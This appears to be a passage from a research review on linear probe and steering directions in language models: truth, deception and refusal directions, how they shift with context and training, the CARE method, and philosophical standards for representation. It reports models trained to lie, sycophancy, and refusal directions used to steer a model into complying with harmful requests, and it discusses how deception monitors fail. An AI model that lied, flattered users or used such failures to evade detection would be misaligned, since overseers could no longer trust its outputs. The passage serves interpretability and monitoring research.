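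The researchers also found directions between the two extremes, which several datasets share. After they erased all linear information about one type of truth, newly trained probes still worked perfectly on their own type but transferred to only some of the other types. A model could therefore have both a general truth direction and several specific ones, which the researchers call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

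For steering, they used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the two answers started with equal odds, the correct answer's share would rise from 50 percent to about 51.2 percent with a specific direction and fall to about 48.3 percent with the general one. The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and close to zero when it favoured the wrong one, so steering would rarely have changed which answer was more likely. The useful specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely,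 but it raised the wrong one more.

Ying and colleagues infer that general directions may be enough for monitoring, while reliable control seems to need specific ones. The experiment is weak evidence for the second claim because all the questions were factual and many of the specific directions came from factual datasets. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which suggests that specific directions helped because they matched the test, not because they were specific. A general direction could lose to the best-matched specific direction in every domain and still have a better average effect, or a better worst case, than any one specific direction. To test this, researchers would have to steer with every direction in every domain.

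### Readable hierarchies that resist steering

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, that readouts and effects respond differently to a change of domain. They examined relations such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level of the hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the lower item's activation to the higher item's. They inverted the map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".

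Accuracy was the share of items for which the correct parent's direction scored highest. To measure causal influence, they subtracted the direction for an item's correct parent and added the direction for another parent. The intervention succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the correct one.

The two measures diverged most clearly in Qwen3 14B. For organisms, its accuracy was 0.80 but only 12 percent of interventions succeeded, compared with 0.90 and 65 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. The measures have different scales, so 0.80 and 0.12 aren't directly comparable within one model. Comparing the two models is more informative, because their accuracy differed modestly while their influence differed greatly. Random directions of the same length almost never worked in any model, so the small influence in Qwen3 14B was real.

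In Llama 3.1 8B, maps estimated in one domain often worked fairly well for reading another domain, but interventions based on them succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the features that affect predictions are more domain-specific than those a probe can read. They also replaced the separate maps with a single map for all domains and levels.

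| Model | Accuracy, one map | Accuracy, separate maps | Causal success, one map | Causal success, separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly shows the expected contrast. Sharing a map reduced its causal success by more than a third and its accuracy by about an eighth. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 14B, both measures fell about equally, and in Qwen3 8B causal success did not fall. So the evidence here that general directions work well for reading out a concept but poorly for steering comes mainly from Llama 3.1 8B.

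Jayabahu gives a starker example of a stable readout with no visible effect. In a model trained with rewards for lying to rivals, a direction fitted on both ally and rival trials read the true bit perfectly. Steering along it by small amounts never produced a truthful answer in 1,000 rival trials at any strength tested. But the model had lied on every trial before steering, and its training to lie might have been too strong for a small push towards truth to change its answers.

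### Does the way of choosing directions create the split?

Part of the difference between function and concept vectors follows from how Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads. They selected concept-vector heads for similar outputs across three formats, so the resulting vectors were, unsurprisingly, similar across those formats. The selection also required a head to distinguish all seven relations at once. A head that represented only antonyms could rank low on both the function-vector and concept-vector lists, even if it did so in every format and strongly affected the answer. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that ranking heads separately for each relation might reveal such heads.

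With probes, the stable direction and the one the model uses can differ even if the model has only one representation of the concept. Suppose an activation is (c + n, n), where c is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is unrelated noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Difference in means gives the direction (1, 0), whose AUROC is only 0.76 because its score includes n. The direction (1, −1) subtracts n and recovers c exactly. It would also keep working in a context where n rose or fell with the concept, so it is the more stable readout.

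Now suppose later layers use only the first number. A step of length one along (1, 0) changes that number by 1, but a step of the same length along (1, −1) changes it by only 0.71. So (1, −1) gives weaker control, even though it is the better and more stable readout. This happens even though the model has no separation between representing the concept and using it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three models. They built a series of directions running from a probe that corrects for such variation to the plain difference in means, and compared their steering effects at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. Directions nearer the difference in means steered more strongly in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, across truthfulness and sentiment. The best probe moved the model's answers only 21 to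 64 percent as much as the difference in means for truthfulness, but steered about as well for sentiment.

This matters for the truthfulness spectrum because Ying and colleagues' directions came from trained classifiers, and a general difference-in-means direction might have steered better than their general probe. It matters less for function and concept vectors, which are sums of average attention head outputs and involve no classifier.

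The pattern has exceptions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression worked best for detection and difference in means worked best for steering. For sycophancy, difference in means worked best for detection, and a probe that learned which tokens to weight worked best for steering. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over whole replies probably diluted the difference-in-means vector used for steering.

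Bajwa and Poesio measured steering by checking whether the vectors changed the model's judgement of a transcript, for instance from "not deceptive" to "deceptive". When they let the model write its own replies to unfamiliar prompts, the same vectors hardly changed how deceptive those replies were.

### Detection and execution, backups, or mixtures

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result. The first is that concept-vector heads detect the relation and function-vector heads apply it. This would explain why the effective vectors depend on format, since choosing option (b) and writing "sweet" require different outputs. But if function-vector heads act on the detected relation, adding a concept vector to a prompt without examples should activate them, and it hardly does. Patching a concept-vector head into a corrupted prompt should also help, and it doesn't. The two sets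 of heads also occupy similar layers, so there is little opportunity for one set to receive the other's output. The explanation could still be right if function-vector heads need a signal from many concept-vector heads at once, because the patching experiments replaced only one head at a time.

The other explanation is that concept-vector heads form a backup circuit, which duplicates the main circuit's work and matters only when that circuit fails. If so, removing them from an undamaged model should do little harm. Pinier and colleagues' results count against this, but not decisively, because they removed so many heads. A more direct test would be to disable the function-vector heads and check whether patching the concept-vector heads then starts to have an effect.

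For truth, Ying and colleagues propose that a general direction is a mixture of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. Suppose factual truth lies along s₁ and sycophancy along s₂, at right angles, and each has length one. The mixture g = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 reads both. If a step along s₁ improves factual answers by e₁ and a step along s₂ changes them by e₂, then for small steps a step along g changes them by

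(e₁ + e₂)/√2.

When e₂ is 0, g still helps, with about 71 percent of the effect of s₁. It does harm only if e₂ is negative and larger in magnitude than e₁. A mixture could therefore explain the harmful effect of −0.07 measured for the sycophancy direction.

However, the experiment can't confirm that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones. The researchers found the specific directions after removing the general ones, so the specific directions are at right angles to the general direction, and no sum of them can equal it. If the general direction is a mixture, it is a mixture of other specific directions, which the researchers didn't steer with in this test.

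Vectors that point in different directions may come from the same parts of the model. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads in twelve models by how strongly their outputs responded to a user's false opinion and, separately, to a false statement. The median overlap between the two lists of top heads was 67 percent. Many of the same heads also responded when a model agreed with opinions that have no right answer, but their outputs then pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction. Pandey therefore argues that low similarity between directions is not evidence of separate mechanisms.

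A model can also carry the same signal in two contexts but depend on it in only one. When Pandey silenced those shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model agreed with users' false claims 81 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. Its accuracy at judging statements without user pressure barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent, although the heads carry the signal there too.

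## Should a concept's direction be allowed to change with context?

When a direction stops separating true answers from false ones in a new context, the mistake may be expecting one direction to work in every context. A language model processes each token using the text before it, so it may well encode a lie in a chess game differently from a lie in a financial report. The best directions for steering towards a concept differ between contexts, and function vectors differ between question formats.

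Training moves directions too. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four ordinary types of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, before the training that turns it into a chat model, and 0.62 in the chat version.

Karlekar and colleagues measured how much using one direction for every context reduces accuracy. They constructed data in which two contexts had conflicting concept directions. The best single direction classified 58 percent of new cases correctly, while a method that gave each context its own direction reached 96 percent.

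### A reply from the model's architecture

The best argument for a fixed direction is that a model's weights do not change with context. Attention heads and the final layer each apply a fixed matrix to every activation h they read. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that if one linear reader w recovers a feature in every context, the information it uses must always lie in the same subspace. Otherwise w·h would differ between some contexts in which the feature has the same value.

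They also trained a small transformer on modular division with a non-linear classifier in place of the usual linear final layer. The classifier reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. This suggests that models encode information along directions partly because the components that read it are linear.

However, the theorem assumes that a single reader works in every context, which critics of fixed directions deny. A model has many attention heads, so one head could read deception in chess and another could read it in financial reports. Even if a single reader does work in every context, the number it computes may track the facts in some conversations and something else in others.

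### A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such a change in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They asked yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and filled in each answer in turn. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was factually correct.

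The resulting direction cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones on new questions when there was no earlier conversation. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The direction now ranked wrong answers above right ones, and the model's own accuracy fell from 99.0 percent to 11.8 percent. The direction may therefore have represented the answer expected in the conversation, much like the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals.

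To rule this out, they fitted a new direction on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling answers by the facts in both cases. They summarised how well it separated the answers by a margin score,

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher overall. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, although it could still disturb an alarm with a fixed threshold.

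Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For generic questions, the margin stayed positive in both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's answers followed the same pattern:

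| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The generic questions were stable partly because the researchers chose the layer using generic questions in these same conversations. But the contrast between the two kinds of question persisted across the later layers, so it does not depend on that choice. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness one, because the right answer to a question about a model's experiences is less clear.

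The reversals were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. They were much weaker after the model told an explicitly fictional story, such as one about a civilisation inside the sun. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat smaller changes than the 27-billion version, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers tested this with a different direction, fitted just before the answer to predict whether it should be "Yes". Adding this direction made the model more likely to say yes to questions about chakras when there was no conversation, but more likely to say no after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects before and after the conversation. These results show that a steering effect can be unstable, but they do not show that the factuality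 direction itself influences answers.

### What changed?

The direction may have partly stopped representing factuality, but it can't have stopped completely, because it still separated right answers from wrong ones on generic questions in the same conversation. Or it may never have represented factuality, and instead tracked something that usually accompanies it, such as the answer an assistant would be expected to stand by.

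Lampinen and colleagues favour another reading, that the representations fit the role the model is playing. The direction could then mean "true for the current role" and keep that meaning across contexts. Their best evidence is a scripted argument in which two copies of a model disagree about whether they are conscious. Scores on questions about consciousness swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its claims about chakras also moved those scores part of the way back.

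The conversation could instead have changed the model's assessment of the facts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt which seems to make a model lie may have changed what it believes. Rapid swings between two sides of an argument make a lasting change of belief less plausible, but the model's beliefs could still have changed temporarily.

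The three readings have different consequences for a developer. If the direction has lost its meaning, the developer needs a new probe. If it tracks truth for a role, it can't serve as a lie detector on its own, because a false claim that suits the role will score as true. If the model's assessment has changed, the probe is working but the model has false beliefs.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin to test whether a role changes a probe's truth scores. They compared false statements that were believed in the period, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements that the character would have rejected. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

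After fine-tuning on a character's answers, beliefs of the period scored 0.43 on the probe, while statements that were accepted then and are still true scored 0.86. The two scores should have been about equal if the probe measured truth for the role. Fine-tuning added only 0.05 to the score for period beliefs, even though the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time. When challenged on a period belief, the model defended it only 14 percent of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character.

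Other kinds of training had larger effects. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores of period beliefs by 0.124, and the model defended them 62 percent of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one narrow area, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. This training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the models relied on false claims in later reasoning 82 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent for the ordinary role-players.

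So a model can play a role without representing the role's claims as true. But these results don't rule out role-play as an explanation for Gemma's reversals, because the two studies used different models, topics and prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored isolated statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers after a long conversation.

Two other experiments complicate the role reading. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had two open models judge statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to Ying and colleagues, the probes followed the answer that the instruction called for rather than the facts. But Ying and colleagues' own probe, trained on expectation-inverted lies, where true statements count as the lies, had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary truth. The score should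 have been near 1 if the probe had learned to recognise what fits the role and near 0 if it had learned literal truth, so the result is closer to literal truth but doesn't clearly match either.

### When is it fair to rename the concept?

If researchers may rename a direction whenever it fails, no result can count against it. They could rename "factual" to "the answer called for" on opposite day, then to "true for the role" in the chakras conversation, and so on. Keeping the name and refitting the direction gives them the same freedom. Lampinen and colleagues had a good reason to refit the direction after opposite day, but they could have refitted it again by adding the chakras conversation to the training data.

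Researchers can inflate a direction's score if they decide after seeing the results where its meaning reverses. Suppose a direction has AUROCs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 in three contexts, an average of 0.47. If the researcher then decides that the direction has the opposite meaning in the last two, the values become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the average rises to 0.80 even though the direction is no better. The higher average is justified only if the researcher said in advance which contexts would reverse the direction's meaning.

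The name "true for the role" could pass such a test. Someone who has not seen the direction's scores would read new conversations and write down what each role would hold true, and these predictions would then be compared with the scores. The conversations should include roles that make true claims as well as false ones, and topics the role has no view on. If the predictions match the scores, the new name explains more than the old one did, just as adding the fictional frame as a variable could explain the reversed steering effect in the earlier example with three contexts. The name would explain nothing if "role" meant only whatever position matches the scores.

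Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, show how to state such predictions precisely. They study how a truth probe's score for a sentence changes when another sentence comes before it. Being told that four children are playing in water should make "The children are wet" more probable. An unrelated sentence should make no difference. They measure this error as

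|p(h after an unrelated sentence) − p(h alone)| / [p(h after a relevant sentence) − p(h alone)],

where p(h) is the probe's probability for the sentence h. If the probability is 0.50 alone, 0.80 after the relevant sentence and 0.56 after an unrelated one, the error is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2. In Llama 2 and OLMo models, probes did respond to relevant sentences, but unrelated ones often moved them too. "True given the context" is therefore too generous a name for a probe with a large error of this kind.

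Schouten and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model might use context. It might treat whatever the text asserts as true, so calling the first sentence incorrect should remove or reverse that sentence's effect. Or it might use its own estimate of whether the first sentence is true, so calling the sentence correct or incorrect should make no difference. No probe can fully meet both expectations if the first sentence has any effect. A researcher who has not chosen between them can count either result as a success.

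Another safeguard is to compare the rival concepts' directions. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a direction that separated period beliefs from falsehoods the character would have rejected. Its cosine with the truth direction was −0.003, so they concluded that their truth probe was not just measuring what the character would say. But two directions with an ordinary cosine near zero can still give similar readouts, so it would be more convincing to test how well each direction classifies the other's cases.

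Their study also shows that refitting can change a conclusion. Character training rotated the truth direction to an average cosine of 0.40 with the original. A probe refitted on each trained model gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era rejected, but the original probe did not show this drop. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did, which supported the refitted probe. Without this behavioural evidence, it would have been hard to say which probe to believe.

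### A shared direction and a residual for each context

Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE) builds the changes into the direction from the start. Karlekar and colleagues designed it to discard spurious correlations while keeping real differences in how the model encodes the concept.

CARE therefore learns a shared direction w₀ and a further direction w_z for each context z. It removes from w_z any part that lies along w₀, which leaves a residual at right angles to the shared direction. With both scaled to length one, the combined score of an activation h is

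c = ŵ₀·h + ŵ_z^⊥·h + b,

where ŵ_z^⊥ is the residual for the activation's own context and b is a constant. Someone who does not know the context can drop the residual and use the shared direction alone.

Training minimises

λ₁ × (error of the combined score) + λ₂ × (error of the residual alone) + λ₃ × (invariance penalty).

The first two terms are errors averaged over the contexts, and the second keeps the residuals informative. The third term is optional and applies only to the shared direction. It can penalise differences in error between contexts, the gap between the worst context's error and the average, or the quantity used in invariant risk minimization.

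In the refusal experiment, the concept was whether a request was harmful, and the two contexts were direct requests and adversarial ones, which hide their purpose behind role-play or hypotheticals. In the training data, 95 percent of harmful requests were adversarial and 95 percent of harmless ones were direct, so a probe that detected only whether a request was direct or adversarial would be right 95 percent of the time. Karlekar and colleagues then tested the probes on data with the correlation removed and on data with it reversed. Such a probe would score 50 percent on the first and 5 percent on the second.

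The table gives the results for Gemma 2B. The last column measures the effect of steering by dividing the probability of an opening that fits the request, such as a refusal when the request is harmful, by that of the opposite opening, averaged per token. A ratio below 1 means that the steered model gives the opposite opening a higher probability.

| Method | Accuracy, correlation as in training | Accuracy, no correlation | Accuracy, correlation reversed | Steering ratio, correlation reversed |
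|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% | 0.044 |
| One direction with the IRM penalty | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% | 1.72 |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% | 0.010 |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% | 0.006 |

The shared direction is a few points less accurate on familiar data but keeps most of that accuracy when the correlation reverses. It also steers the model well. In a separate test on toxic text, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared on demographic groups absent from training, in all three model settings.

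However, adding the residual made the probe about as fragile as difference in means, probably because nearly all adversarial requests in training were harmful. A residual can therefore reduce the error by using adversarial style as evidence of harm. It was meant to capture what is special about the concept in each context, but it can also capture a spurious correlation. For this model, a developer who knew the context would have done better to ignore the context when reading the concept.

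The gain from the shared direction was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B. With the correlation reversed, CARE's accuracy was 44.5 percent at one layer and 51.5 percent at another, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Difference in means scored lower, at 24.0 and 22.7 percent.

### Reading at chance and steering strongly

Karlekar and colleagues also tested the Gemma directions on 400 requests from WildGuard, a safety dataset they had not used in training. The requests were split equally among four groups: harmful and adversarial, harmful only, adversarial only, and neither. The test included the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had released for this model.

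| Direction | Accuracy on WildGuard | Steering ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction | 50.0% | 0.0161 |
| Difference in means | 65.2% | 0.0177 |
| CARE, shared direction | 79.7% | 0.0108 |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 64.7% | 0.0102 |

Using the original refusal direction to identify harmful requests worked no better than guessing. Yet when researchers used it to steer the model towards complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, the opening they steered towards became about 62 times as probable per token as the fitting one. Both results can hold because the researchers chose which way to steer from each request's true label, rather than by using the direction to classify it.

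The accuracy of 50 percent may also understate how well the direction separates the requests. A probe whose threshold puts every request in one class scores exactly 50 percent on a balanced sample, even if it ranks the requests well. An AUROC would settle this because it measures the ranking without a threshold. The combined method's steering ratios also need caution, because it pushes at full strength along two perpendicular directions, which makes its total push about 41 percent longer than that of a single direction.

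### The swap test

Karlekar and colleagues tested whether residuals carry part of a concept by giving each example the residual from the wrong context. The swap cost is the accuracy with the right residual minus the accuracy with the wrong one. They checked the test on data with a known structure, using activations from GPT-2 as noise. When the concept lay entirely along the shared direction, the swap cost was close to zero. It was positive but modest when each context also had its own component, and large when the contexts had conflicting directions.

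In the last case, the contexts share little besides a label. Unless later layers process the two directions in the same way, it would be clearer to give them two names than to call them one concept whose direction changes. Where contexts do share a useful direction, a researcher has some reason to keep a single name.

Residuals can be harmful even when swapping them between contexts changes nothing. Suppose an activation is (d, s), where d is 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and s is 2 for role-play and −2 for ordinary conversation. If the shared direction is (1, 0) and both contexts have the residual (0, 1), swapping the residuals has no effect. But adding the residual to the shared direction gives the score d + s, whose sign depends only on the format. If format matches deception in 95 percent of the training texts, the combined probe's accuracy falls from 95 to 5 percent when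 the correlation reverses, while the shared direction stays perfect. The evaluation should therefore also compare accuracy with and without the residual on data that break the correlation.

### What CARE assumes about contexts

In this example, the error of the combined score would be the same if (0, 1) were the shared direction and (1, 0) the residual, because only their sum matters, so something else must determine which part is shared. Karlekar and colleagues prove that CARE can recover the right parts if some weighted average of the context-specific components is zero and both labels are equally common in every context. The labels in the refusal experiment were split 95 to 5, so the proof does not explain the experiment's success. The invariance penalty does not explain it either, because the version of CARE that was selected for Gemma by validation did not use one.

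The context labels may matter less than the method's name suggests. In an experiment on singular and plural subjects, Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the context labels. Flipping half removed all information about the real contexts. With the training correlation reversed, the shared direction's accuracy changed only from 77.6 to 75.0 percent in the Ministral 3B model and rose from 83.5 to 88.0 percent in GPT-2. The researchers interpret this as robustness to labelling errors. It also suggests that much of the shared direction's advantage comes from learning two perpendicular directions at once rather than from comparing real contexts. In Ministral, for example, the residual may have absorbed the misleading feature, leaving the shared direction to capture what remained.

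Even if the labels can be noisy, the training data must contain exceptions to the misleading pattern. About 25 of the 500 refusal examples were harmful direct requests or harmless adversarial ones. Without them, the data could not have separated harm from style, just as Jayabahu's ally trials could not separate truth from the prescribed answer. Finding even 25 such exceptions may be difficult for spontaneous deception.

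The residuals take more work because someone has to divide the data into contexts before training, collect labelled examples in each, and identify the context whenever the probe is used. This is feasible for direct and adversarial requests but much harder when the context is a stage in a conversation, one of several settings where, according to *Representations in Motion* (2026), representations reorganise as text accumulates. In the argument about consciousness, Gemma's scores reversed from one message to the next, so a residual for "conversations about consciousness" would have been wrong about half the time.

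## What standards have been proposed, and which suit monitoring, control and explanation?

Whether a direction that changes with context should have a single name depends on what people want that name to guarantee. Philosophers have proposed conditions under which part of a language model represents something. Most of their proposals test both what information can be read from the activations and what the model does with it, but they differ on how many contexts the representation must cover.

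### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a model's activations represent a property of its inputs if they carry information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. One of Harding's examples is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

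Harding measures information by mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property, h is the activation and H measures uncertainty. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe sets a minimum for the information. For example, if half of a set of texts are deceptive, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on new texts then shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. But a feature that merely accompanies deception in those texts would satisfy this condition too.

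Mutual information allows for error, because a correlation can hold overall and fail in a particular case. Some philosophers use a stricter notion of information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true, which would rule out misrepresentation.

Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information about a property by reducing that information, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and checking whether the model does worse at its task. This is hard for two reasons. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce what every plausible probe can read, which is stricter than ablating the one direction a researcher found. The activation also carries other information that the task may require. For example, a model choosing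 between "wave" and "waves" after "The man with the children" may need both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. If an intervention on number also damaged the information about structure, a worse prediction would not show which the model had used.

Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. A direction could meet all three for lies told in role-play and none for lies in financial reports, and the second result would not count against the first under Harding's standard.

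### Belief and the case for uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for judging whether a representation of truth is enough like a belief to be called one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence means that they roughly obey logic and do not change when a sentence is rephrased. If a probe classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also classify "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test coherence even where they don't know the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent set of beliefs should not give both answers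 a high probability.

Neither condition can distinguish truth from properties that coincide with it in the data. Researchers label their examples using settled facts, which are usually also widely believed and easy to verify online. This is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity, which requires the same way of decoding truth to work across subjects. If it does, a researcher can read the model's beliefs on questions whose answers nobody knows. They apply the condition strictly, so if truth lies along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for plants, that counts as two ways of decoding.

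A direction that is uniform across cities, numbers and plants could represent "widely believed" rather than truth. Telling the two apart requires testing the direction on a subject that many people are wrong about.

Herrmann and Levinstein also concede that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to people studying the model. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They accept that Marks and Tegmark's finding of different truth directions for closely related kinds of statement is weak evidence against uniformity in current models. They also allow that what counts as uniform depends on the available methods. If researchers had a theory of which layer or direction to examine for each kind of sentence, a method that followed it could count as uniform even though the directions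 varied.

A shared direction with a residual for each context could count as uniform by that standard, provided one can tell in advance which residual applies. The direction that reversed from one message to the next in Gemma's argument about consciousness would be much harder to count as uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to require some stability in a model's beliefs over a conversation, but they leave open how much.

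Their condition on use is the hardest to test. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella and a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, this is evidence that it uses the representation. But accurate beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, and the two will give different answers. So counting true answers after steering is a poor test of whether a model uses a truth direction unless we know the model's goal.

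### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops Harding's third condition. Yetman argues that four conditions are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robust" means that small changes in the circumstances do not disrupt the behaviour. Yetman does not say that all four conditions are necessary.

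Harding wanted representations to be capable of being wrong, because correct ones should explain a system's successes and incorrect ones its failures. Yetman replies that this depends on how the system uses the representation. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that is correct only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. So accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, and Yetman sees no need to require that something can be wrong for it to count as a representation. Another worry is that knowledge is representational, even though nobody can know something false.

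The map examples show that error does not always cause failure, but Harding requires only that error be possible. For concept directions, that requirement is useful in practice because it discourages researchers from renaming a direction whenever it gives a wrong reading.

Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task. Someone with a map of Toronto can travel between any two parts of the city, and the map explains all these journeys. This suggests that a deception direction should help explain lies in several kinds of task. Yetman's objection differs from Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity, which concerns how widely a representation can be read rather than how widely it explains behaviour.

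| Standard | Readable information | Breadth | Causal role | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Required | One task | Required | Required |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Required, as accuracy | Many subjects, as a matter of degree | Required, as a matter of degree | Follows from representing truth |
| Yetman | Required | Robust behaviour across tasks where the feature matters | Required | Not required |

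All three standards are too demanding for monitoring or control alone, because they require both readable information and a causal role.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose a standard that depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. They recommend first stating exactly what quantity the claim is about, which statisticians call the estimand. The researcher should then identify which of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question it belongs to, and say which rival explanations the evidence leaves open.

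The levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with refusal:

| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
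| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on that run | The same change will work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one, and even evidence at the right level can fit more than one claim. Joshi and colleagues compare this to identifying which of two iron filings is magnetised, which can be done with a magnet but not by looking at the filings or weighing them. Similarly, a dataset in which every honest text is also formal cannot separate honesty from formality. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating a label as a fact about both a direction and the set of contrasts that produced it, and testing the label on other contrasts.

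They are more pessimistic about counterfactuals than seems necessary for simple interventions. A researcher can run a model on the same prompt twice, with and without a change to one activation, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test, such as whether the model would have refused had it represented the request as harmful. The researcher has to decide which other numbers in the activation to hold fixed, and rerunning the model can't settle that choice.

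Pearl's levels also don't account for how many contexts the evidence covers. An AUROC from one dataset and an AUROC from twenty contexts are both evidence of association. A monitor can therefore need evidence from many contexts but none from interventions. Joshi and colleagues treat the move to new conditions as a separate problem, which requires assumptions about what stays the same.

The degree of uniqueness needed also depends on the task. For classification, Joshi and colleagues require only a representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering may require finding the right group of directions without distinguishing between its members. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual components.

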